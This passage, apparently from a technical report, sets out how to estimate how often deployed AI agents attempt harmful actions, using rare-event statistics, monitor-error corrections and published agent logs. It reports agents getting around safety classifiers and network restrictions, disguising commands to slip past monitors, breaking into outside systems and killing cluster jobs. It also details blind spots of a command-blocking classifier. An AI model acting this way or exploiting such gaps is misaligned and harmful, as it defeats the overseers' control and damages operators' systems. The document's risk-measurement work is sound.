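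The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that models learn from. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for that model would have been about 2.5-fold. But these predictions were from one release of a chat product to the next, and its users probably changed their habits little between releases. A company that moves an agent from bug fixes to database migrations would see a much larger shift in its task mix.

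### What a small count allows

The probabilities in the formula usually come from counting attempts in a sample of sessions. If every session has the same probability *p* of an attempt, independently of the others, the count in *n* sessions follows a binomial distribution. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this model for software failures and give the chance of at least one as

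1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*np*</sup>

The approximation on the right comes from the Poisson distribution, which is very close to the binomial when *p* is small and *n* is large. It depends only on the expected count, *np*, so it works equally well when exposure is measured in hours or tool calls.

By the same expression, the chance of seeing no attempts in a sample is e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the real rate were higher than 3/*n*, a sample with no attempts would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 10,000 sessions contain no attempts, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is about 60 attempts a year for a company with 200,000 sessions a year.

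Counts above zero are also consistent with a wide range of true rates. The intervals in this table come from the Poisson distribution and have a 5% chance of error at each end, except for the interval in the first row, which has only an upper limit.

| Attempts in 10,000 sessions | Best estimate per year at 200,000 sessions | 90% interval per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 to 95 |
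| 3 | 60 | 16 to 155 |
| 10 | 200 | 109 to 339 |

The typical relative error is one divided by the square root of the number of attempts counted, so it is 50% with four attempts and 10% with 100. More sessions improve precision only by adding attempts, so rare behaviour takes many sessions to measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that already score almost perfectly on benchmarks. The difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability matters a great deal in use, but plain sampling needs impractically many runs to detect it. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 runs without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

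Published safety results often fall far short of that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no case of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of a model, which is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 930. The paper's own example compares a model before and after training to write more secure code. Running each version 2,000 times typically produced no failures in either, so those runs could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

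### Adding earlier evidence

An analyst rarely starts from complete ignorance. There may be a rate from a similar agent, a staged test or an expert's estimate, and Bayesian statistics gives a way to combine it with a new count. The usual choice for Poisson counts is to describe the earlier belief about the rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Roughly, the analyst believes as much as if someone had already watched *b* sessions and seen *a* attempts. Littlewood and Strigini give the update for software failures. After *x* new events in *t* new units of exposure, the parameters become *a* + *x* and *b* + *t*, and the expected rate moves from *a*/*b* to

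(*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*)

Two analysts might both expect 1 attempt in 2,000 sessions, or 100 attempts a year at 200,000 sessions a year. One holds this belief weakly (*a* = 1, *b* = 2,000) and the other strongly (*a* = 10, *b* = 20,000). Both then look at 10,000 sessions.

| Earlier belief | New attempts | Updated rate | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 1 in 12,000 | 17 |
| Weak | 3 | 4 in 12,000 | 67 |
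| Strong | 0 | 10 in 30,000 | 67 |
| Strong | 3 | 13 in 30,000 | 87 |

The two analysts started from the same number, but after a clean sample their estimates differ by a factor of four, so it is essential to state how much weight the earlier estimate carries. The first analyst's figure of 17 is an average over the yearly rates that analyst still considers possible. The 95% upper limit on those rates is 50 a year, not far below the 60 from the rule of three.

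Williams and colleagues use a minimal version of this method. They add half an event to every count and one to every sample size, so that 0 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 20,000. This keeps the ratios between rates finite when a count is zero. For the 200,000-session company, it would give an estimate of 10 attempts a year, which is a reasonable placeholder but not cautious enough for a LOPA.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for an observer with no earlier belief about the failure rate, a failure-free period leaves an even chance of a failure within the next period of the same length. After 10,000 sessions without an attempt, an agent would have a 50% chance of making one in the next 10,000, and only about a 5% chance of making none in the next 200,000.

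### Correcting for missed attempts and false alarms

In practice, a company counts alerts from a monitor rather than real attempts, and the monitor misses some attempts and flags some harmless sessions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions contain real attempts, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 0.4% of the harmless sessions. It then flags 80 sessions with real attempts and about 400 harmless ones, for a total of about 480. Counting every alert as an attempt would overstate the rate almost fivefold.

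Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and they use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct for it:

true rate = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the alert rate is 0.48%, so the true rate is (0.0048 − 0.004) / (0.8 − 0.004), which is about 0.001, or 100 sessions in 100,000. The formula comes from writing the alert rate as the sum of the rates of real and false alerts, then solving for the true rate.

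The correction is unreliable when attempts are rare, because it subtracts one number from another of nearly the same size. If the analyst assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the same 480 alerts would give an estimate of 226 attempts. A rate of 0.45% would give 38, and 0.5% would give a negative number. Even if both error rates are right, the number of alerts would typically vary by chance by about 22 from one such sample to the next, which moves the estimate by about 28 attempts.

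Having reviewers read all 480 flagged sessions removes most of the problem, because the false-alarm rate no longer matters. If they find 80 real attempts, dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives an estimate of 100. The estimate still depends on the detection rate, and would be 200 if that rate were really 40%. The same adjustment applies when reviewers find no attempts. With 80% detection, finding none in 10,000 sessions is consistent with a rate of up to 3.75 in 10,000, or 75 a year instead of 60.

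Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is a weak check on what the monitor misses. In the example, 20 of the 99,520 unflagged sessions contain attempts, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. The upper bound from the rule of three would then be about 300 missed attempts. It is better to measure the detection rate directly by planting known attempts for the monitor to detect, provided they resemble real ones.

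In the GPT-5 study, comparing the rates from before and after release can miss errors that affect both. Williams and colleagues used another model to grade both sets of conversations, and say that their rates are the outputs of these graders, which may be imperfect. If a grader wrongly flags 10 conversations in every 100,000, it inflates both the forecast and the observed rate, so the forecast can still look accurate. That error hardly matters for a behaviour with thousands of cases per 100,000, but it would be a large part of a rate of 35 per 100,000.

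### Long sessions

When the rate is per tool call, the analyst has to convert it to a chance per session. The formula for many sessions also works for many calls within one session, as long as every call has the same risk and the calls are independent. At 1 attempt per 100,000 calls, a session of 1,000 calls has a 1% chance of at least one attempt. With 10,000 calls the chance is 9.5%, and with 100,000 it is 63%.

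Short sessions used to be the norm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found from developers' own data that 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At the rate above, ten calls carry a risk of only 1 in 10,000. Agents that work unattended for a day make far more calls, so a per-session rate from 2025 would probably be too low for them.

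The assumption that each call carries an equal, independent risk is doubtful for agents. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones, which invalidates the standard statistical bounds. If an agent becomes more likely to try something drastic after repeated failures, late calls are riskier than early ones, and a rate from short sessions understates the risk of long ones. If most attempts come from misreading the instruction at the start, extra calls add little risk, and the formula overstates the risk of long sessions. Grouping logged sessions by length and computing a separate rate for each group would show which is the case.

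The expected number of failures equals the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability, even if the queries influence one another, provided that the probability is a true average over the queries people send. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula but presents it as an approximation that assumes independent queries. Dependence does affect the chance of at least one failure and the width of the interval around the estimate.

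### Clustered attempts

Attempts that share a cause tend to cluster. One project with confusing folder names, one badly written instruction that a team reuses, or one faulty tool can produce attempts in many sessions. Counting repeated tries within a session as one event doesn't remove this clustering, because it spans sessions.

Suppose 10,000 logged sessions contain 20 attempts. The best estimate for a year of 200,000 sessions is then 400 attempts, with a 90% interval of about 265 to 580 if the attempts are independent. If all 20 came from four badly configured projects with five attempts each, the log contains only four independent events. The best estimate is still 400, but the interval widens to about 140 to 920. As a rule of thumb, clusters of equal size widen an interval by a factor of the square root of the cluster size.

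Clustering also weakens the evidence from a sample with no attempts. If the 10,000 sessions came from 500 jobs that each ran 20 times, and either every session of a job contains an attempt or none does, the sample has only 500 independent observations. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 500, or 1,200 attempts a year instead of 60. Real jobs will fall between this extreme and fully independent sessions. An analyst can estimate the clustering by checking how often attempts recur within the same project, and can compute the interval by resampling whole projects instead of single sessions.

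### When the model changes

All these calculations assume a constant rate, but a new model or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can change the rate suddenly. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that failure probabilities need to come from new runs whenever someone updates or replaces the model.

Older software had a similar problem with repairs. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They also give a formula for a method whose *n* previous products all met the requirement. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next product meets it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four acceptable models, the fifth would still have a 1 in 6 chance of being unacceptable.

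Some of the old data is still useful, however. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the simple guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and the simulation was no better overall for GPT-5.4. Of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, nine had rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The previous model's rate was thus a useful starting point for many behaviours and a bad one for others, but we can't tell which from the old count.

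One compromise is to keep the old evidence at a fraction of its weight. Suppose a company saw 3 attempts in 100,000 sessions before an update and 2 in 5,000 sessions after it.

| Treatment of the old sessions | Estimated rate | Attempts per year at 200,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 5 in 105,000 | 10 |
| One-tenth weight | 2.3 in 15,000 | 31 |
| Ignored | 2 in 5,000 | 80 |

The choice of weight is a judgement, and here it changes the estimate eightfold. The low estimate is hard to defend because, at the old rate, the new sessions would have contained 0.15 attempts on average, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1%.

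Rates can also drift while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Weekly counts would show this drift, which a single yearly total hides.

### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to sample

A company may want to estimate the rate of an action too rare to appear in its sample. Researchers have tried two methods. One predicts the rate from near misses, and the other makes the action more common and then works back to its rate in the original model.

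The first method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A model's output is partly random, so each request has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if no bad output appears in a test. The researchers measure this probability for every request in a test set and take the ten highest values. On a suitable scale, these lie close to a straight line, which they extend to predict the probability for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

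On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks shrinks the exponent in the probability of the riskiest one by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest task in 100 has a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of a harmful attempt and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The riskiest task in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In this example, most of the average risk comes from kinds of task that occur less than once in 1,000, so a test with 1,000 tasks would probably miss most of it.

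Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. They also tested multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. For these questions, the forecast of how many system prompts would lead to a bad choice was off by about a factor of ten on average, while a simpler statistical model was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

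A factor of ten is about the error that Bridges and colleagues expect in any LOPA factor, so the method could be accurate enough. But choosing an answer from a list differs greatly from issuing a delete command after 300 tool calls, and Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests came from the same distribution as the real ones. Measuring the probabilities is also harder for agents. The probability of a fixed short answer can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, but an agent would have to run the same task many times. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 10,000, measuring it takes tens of thousands of runs.

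Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting how likely the riskiest prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they chose to illustrate a large error. They show that random noise usually pushes the forecast up, that a bend in the line that the method assumes is straight can push it either way, and that the forecast is too low when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks.

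The last of these errors is the most worrying for agents. If only one session in 50,000 has both a credential mismatch and an overpowered token, the combination seen at PocketOS, a test of 1,000 sessions will almost certainly miss it, and the near misses in the other sessions may show no sign of the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only people who can train the model can use the method.

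In the second approach, importance sampling, researchers sample from a model altered to fail more often and give each failure less weight to compensate. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failure, that failure counts as one-thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used unsafe versions of a model and matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only on two small models. On the smaller model, its estimates for the rarest events used 128 samples each and were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

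Reichherzer and colleagues combine this reweighting with extrapolation. They compare a model before and after safety training, then shift it in the direction opposite to that training until failures are common. They use those failures to estimate how fast the rate falls as the model is shifted back to its safety-trained state. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method needed about 1,000 labelled runs to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, whereas direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands.

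When a failure can take several forms, amplification can miss some of them. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, gives the example of a model that might call the user a "numbskull" or a "buffoon". If the altered model says only the first more often, the extrapolation leaves out the second. Reichherzer and colleagues saw something similar when failures took more than one form, and their reweighted estimates were sometimes far off. Agents can destroy data in many ways. In July 2026, one emptied a database through a command for comparing two database structures. An altered agent might run obvious delete commands far more often without being any more likely to do this.

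These methods also need access that most companies lack. The method from Reichherzer and colleagues requires two versions of the model and the full probabilities of every next token, which a developer has but a customer renting the model usually does not. These methods also estimate only how often the model fails on given prompts. The yearly frequency depends on how often the agent meets such situations in real work too, which resampling the model cannot measure.

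### How low a rate anyone can prove

Safety engineers reached the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. Aircraft makers had to show that critical systems would fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would need to run for more than a million years to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

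Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the common faults surface early, and each later one takes longer to find and improves reliability less when it is removed. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 fixes, its total running time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 fixes it was 70 times. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

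Strong earlier beliefs don't help much either, unless there are good grounds for them. Littlewood and Strigini show that an analyst can't conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the typical time to failure is a million hours, unless the analyst essentially believed it from the start.

Agents can be tested faster than aircraft because many copies can run at once and a simulated session can be shorter than a real one. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that fast testing can make very low rates measurable for a system that gets few inputs. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much larger tests feasible, but say that doubt then shifts to whether the test setup and the judge of each result can be trusted. The 21-fold error for GPT-5.4 is an example, since most of the large errors in that study came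 from the test environment and more simulated conversations would not have removed them.

Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that others have read into their work, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The rate that can be proved depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. The company with 200,000 sessions a year would need 600,000 sessions without an attempt, or three years of use, to show with 95% confidence that attempts happen no more than once a year. To show that they happen no more than once a decade, it would need 6 million such sessions, or 30 years, and it will have changed models many times by then. A developer with millions of users could collect that many sessions within days, but they would cover a different mix of tasks in other environments.

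Littlewood and Strigini instead recommend designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the software being almost perfect. In a LOPA, a company that can show only that attempts stay below 60 a year can still meet a limit of one loss in ten years if no more than 1 attempt in 600 gets through everything between the command and the loss.

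## Logs of deployed agents

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from the logs of deployed agents. Each figure gives part of an initiating event frequency, such as the exposure or an upper limit, but none is itself such a frequency.

### How many calls cannot be undone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on its models. Claude read each call and the conversation before it, then classified the field of work, the possible harm and whether the action was reversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and about 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

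The 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, measures how often a mistake would be permanent, not how often agents attempted something harmful. Most of those emails were presumably ones that somebody wanted to send. The study does not measure what share of the irreversible calls were unauthorised. A company whose agents make 2 million calls a year with the same mix of work would have 16,000 irreversible calls. If 1 in 1,000 of them were unauthorised, the company would have 16 attempts a year, and if 1 in 100,000 were, it would have about one every six years.

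The 0.8% also leaves out some attempts. A grader could reasonably call deleting a database reversible if a good backup exists, but the deletion would still be an attempt if nobody had authorised it.

A percentage this small is sensitive to grading errors. If Claude wrongly marked 1 in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8%. The researchers checked the classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading the customers' calls. They also could not separate real work from tests. Of the groups of calls they list, the one with the highest average risk score (6.0 out of 10) consisted of planting hidden code to steal access keys, and they believe many such calls came from security evaluations.

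The task mix also needs a correction because the sample counts API calls, not sessions. Suppose a coding session takes 100 calls and any other session takes 10. If coding makes up half of all calls, it makes up only 9% of sessions. The researchers could not link calls into sessions, so an analyst who uses rates per session can't take the task mix directly from this study.

Anthropic has session data for Claude Code because it runs the product. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is about 1,000 hours a year per user, a rough starting point for estimating exposure in hours. Agent running time can be higher or lower, because one person can run several agents at once and an agent can sit idle while its user reads.

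### Monitors that read finished runs

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it uses its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review what its employees' coding agents have done. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from employees deliberately provoking misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT 5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* gives the same figures.

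This monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them, so it does not prevent any of the events it counts, which is an advantage when counting attempts. But "tens of millions" and "many" are vague enough to be consistent with a wide range of rates.

| Runs monitored | Share of alerts from deliberate tests | Real alerts per 100,000 runs | Alerts per year at 200,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 50% | 2.5 | 5 |
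| 20 million | 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 million | 50% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 90 million | 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The highest rate is more than 20 times the lowest, without correcting for attempts that the monitor missed or harmless runs that it flagged. OpenAI says that the monitor caught everything employees had reported separately, which is some evidence about its detection rate. For example, if employees had reported 30 incidents, catching all 30 would make a miss rate above about 10% unlikely, but only for the kind of incident that employees notice.

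The alerts also cover different events from the attempts in a LOPA. OpenAI was looking for misalignment, and its examples include agents that disguised commands to get them past a monitor and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. An agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake isn't disguising anything, so it might not trigger an alert. The count therefore probably omits some very destructive events, while including some that destroy nothing.

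The absence of top-level alerts is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, no such alerts in 20 million runs puts the rate below about 1 in 7 million if the monitor catches every case. But an agent with a coherent hidden plan would have a reason to avoid the monitor, so the detection rate is least certain for the events these alerts are meant to catch.

Anthropic publishes a comparable figure in its system cards. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it reports that monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. It found such behaviour in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, about as often as with the earlier Mythos 5. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, it reports the same upper limit of 0.01% for workarounds of classifiers and permission checks.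 In both cases, Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

A completion is usually a single response from the model, and an agent may need one for every tool call. If a company runs 20,000 sessions a year with 100 completions each, a rate below 0.01% of completions means fewer than 200 events a year. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of runs are also less than 0.01%, but of whole runs. If each run has 100 completions, the same percentage under Anthropic's measure, which counts completions, allows 100 times as many events per run.

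An upper limit is also a poor way to track a trend. If the rate rose from 1 in 10 million completions to 1 in 1 million, "fewer than 0.01%" would still be true. The models also change quickly, and Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the next system card in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

To estimate the number of attempts from such alerts, an analyst has to divide by the monitor's detection rate, so tests of the monitor matter as much as its alerts. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers evaluations of the company's offline monitoring and treats blocking controls, such as sandboxes and classifiers, separately. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) needs the same separation, because only the blocking controls can be protection layers.

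### Which transcripts belong in the denominator

Even after a nearly complete search of the logs, researchers must still decide which transcripts to count in the denominator of the rate. In the cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into real systems, a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such cases. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000 transcripts. It missed a group of transcripts from other tests in which Claude also had access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

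Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The rate was therefore about 1 in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than in the first search.

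The rate was lower in the second search because of the hundreds of millions of transcripts it added, not because the models had become safer. Of all the transcripts, 98% showed no sign of internet access, which a model needs to break into an outside system. In LOPA terms, internet access is an enabling condition, and the rate of 1 in 120 million already includes its probability. Multiplying that rate by the chance that an agent has internet access would count the condition twice.

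These figures come from tests and training runs, so neither is a rate for deployed agents. The same problem arises in a company's logs. If only one agent in fifty can reach the live database, the analyst must decide whether to divide by all sessions or only by sessions in which the agent could reach it, and then choose an enabling condition that matches that denominator.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

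Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to counting the events that a LOPA needs, because it separates harm the user asked for from harm the user did not ask for. The study compares two ways of supervising Claude Code. In manual mode, the user approves or refuses each command. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the commands instead and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

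Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action and one for how severe the harm was.

| Severity | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
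| 7 | Damage to a production system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of a company's source code |

The PocketOS deletion would score at least 7 for severity and very low for explicitness. In manual mode, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual mode also had a higher rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

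Neither percentage is a share of all sessions. Suppose people run 1 million sessions in manual mode. If the pipeline flags 1 session in 1,000, 6.3% of the flagged sessions is 63, or about 1 in 16,000 of all sessions. If it flags 1 in 100, the count is 630, or about 1 in 1,600. Any harmful sessions the pipeline missed would add to both totals.

The comparison between the modes also depends on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each. If it flagged 1,000 sessions per million in manual mode and 3,000 per million in auto mode, manual mode would have 63 sessions with serious harm and auto mode would have 72. A higher flagging rate in auto mode is plausible because agents do more before anyone looks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

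People may also use the two modes for different tasks. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode for that kind of work and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual mode will have more of the sessions in which a mistake reaches severity 7, even if its users are just as good at catching mistakes.

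Both percentages measure harm that got past a safeguard, so they understate attempts, and by different amounts. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which Anthropic reports alongside the flagged sessions, gives some idea of the difference. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

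Suppose those rates held for real attempts, and that 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode contained 63 cases of serious harm in manual mode and 24 in auto mode. Including those that were stopped, agents would have made about 73 attempts in manual mode and 218 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have had three times as many attempts, despite having fewer cases of serious harm.

The real catch rates probably differ, because the planted commands were blatant and the testers were not working on their own code. But an analyst who uses 2.4% as the starting frequency and then includes auto mode as a protection layer would count its effect twice.

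### Counting blocked commands

The missing attempts should be in the log of commands that auto mode blocked. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes in about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped the commands, so the attempt caused no loss to report.

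Most of the actions that Claude Code's auto mode blocks are probably not very interesting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that decides what to block, and the errors it makes. Commands that only read or search files and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go through it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage blocked.

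On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. On 52 real overeager actions, they missed 17%. When attempts are rare, even a 0.4% error rate on harmless calls would make most blocks false alarms. If agents at the company with 2 million calls a year made 20 attempts, the classifier would block about 17 of them and some 8,000 harmless calls, so only about 1 block in 480 would be a real attempt. If only a quarter of the calls reached the classifier and the 0.4% applied to those, the proportion would still be about 1 in 120.

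False alarms make customers' denial rates hard to interpret. A team at Gusto found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is working. But if each call independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a block even if no agent attempted anything harmful. Gusto's agents may well have attempted harmful actions, but we can't tell from the 10% figure alone.

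If reviewers read the blocked commands and found 17 real attempts, dividing by the detection rate of 83% would give an estimate of about 20 attempts. The test set has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but the estimate would still be between 19 and 24.

Those 52 cases may not resemble the attempts a company wants to count, which is a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes attempts that nobody noticed. The miss rate also varies with the kind of command.

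| Commands used in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding runs | 7% |

The last row comes from tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo's attacks initially got past the classifier 12% of the time. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, so the rows do not all describe the same version. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

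In most of the missed real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Block logs will therefore tend to undercount overeager steps, in which the agent goes further than a real instruction allows. Using a single detection rate for all causes of harmful attempts would hide this undercount.

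Some attempts cannot appear in the block log. Anthropic allows edits inside the project folder, reasoning that users can review them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. If a user has no version control, an edit could destroy the only copy of a document, and the log would not show a block. Users can also set rules that let chosen commands skip the classifier, although auto mode suspends the broadest of these.

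Other attempts appear in the logs many times. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. It hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that keeps trying could therefore leave up to 20 entries while pursuing one goal, and those entries should count as one event.

Refusals by users in manual mode are an even weaker basis for a count. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and they can refuse the other 3% for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another method. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If real users behave the same way, refusals will become rarer late in a session even when the agent attempts harmful actions just as often.

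### What a log has to record

A company that designs its own logs can avoid some of these problems. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out what logs must contain to make it possible to predict how a change to an agent or its safeguards would affect harm. The method replays each logged run under the new rule, up to the first point where that rule would have led to a different action.

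In an invented example, a monitor gives the four steps of an agent's run risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the agent carries out all four. The company that deployed the agent wants to know what would have happened with a gate that ends a run at the first score above 0.94. The gate would have stopped the run just before the third step, and the log shows everything up to that point.

The log may not show whether stopping the run at the third step would have prevented any harm. If it records only that the run caused harm, the harm could have come at the second step, before the gate would have acted, or at the fourth, which the gate would have prevented. The company also has to decide how to value a stopped run, for example as a failed task with no further harm. If the gate would instead have refused the third step and let the agent try something else, the log could not show what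 the agent would have done next, because the agent never received a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of the first of these gaps. They replayed 300 runs under a stopping gate and calculated the highest harm rate consistent with the log at 95% confidence. When the log recorded harm at each step, the limit was 6.4%. Without that field, they had to treat every unclear case as harmful, which raised the limit to 15.9%, and more runs of the same kind would not have resolved the unclear cases.

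One study of refusals logged 7,200 runs in a sandbox, a closed test environment where an agent acted by typing commands. It defined harm as any executed command that broke the sandbox's rules, which happened in about 34% of runs without a gate to refuse risky commands. The study then predicted the effect of two gates that refuse such commands but let the agent retry, and compared the predictions with live runs.

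| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would refuse a command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rates consistent with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after rerunning the refused cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The lower end of each range applies if the agent gives up after a refusal, and the upper end applies if it breaks the rules whenever it gets another step. Zhao and colleagues had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. They could not tell from the log alone whether to approve either gate.

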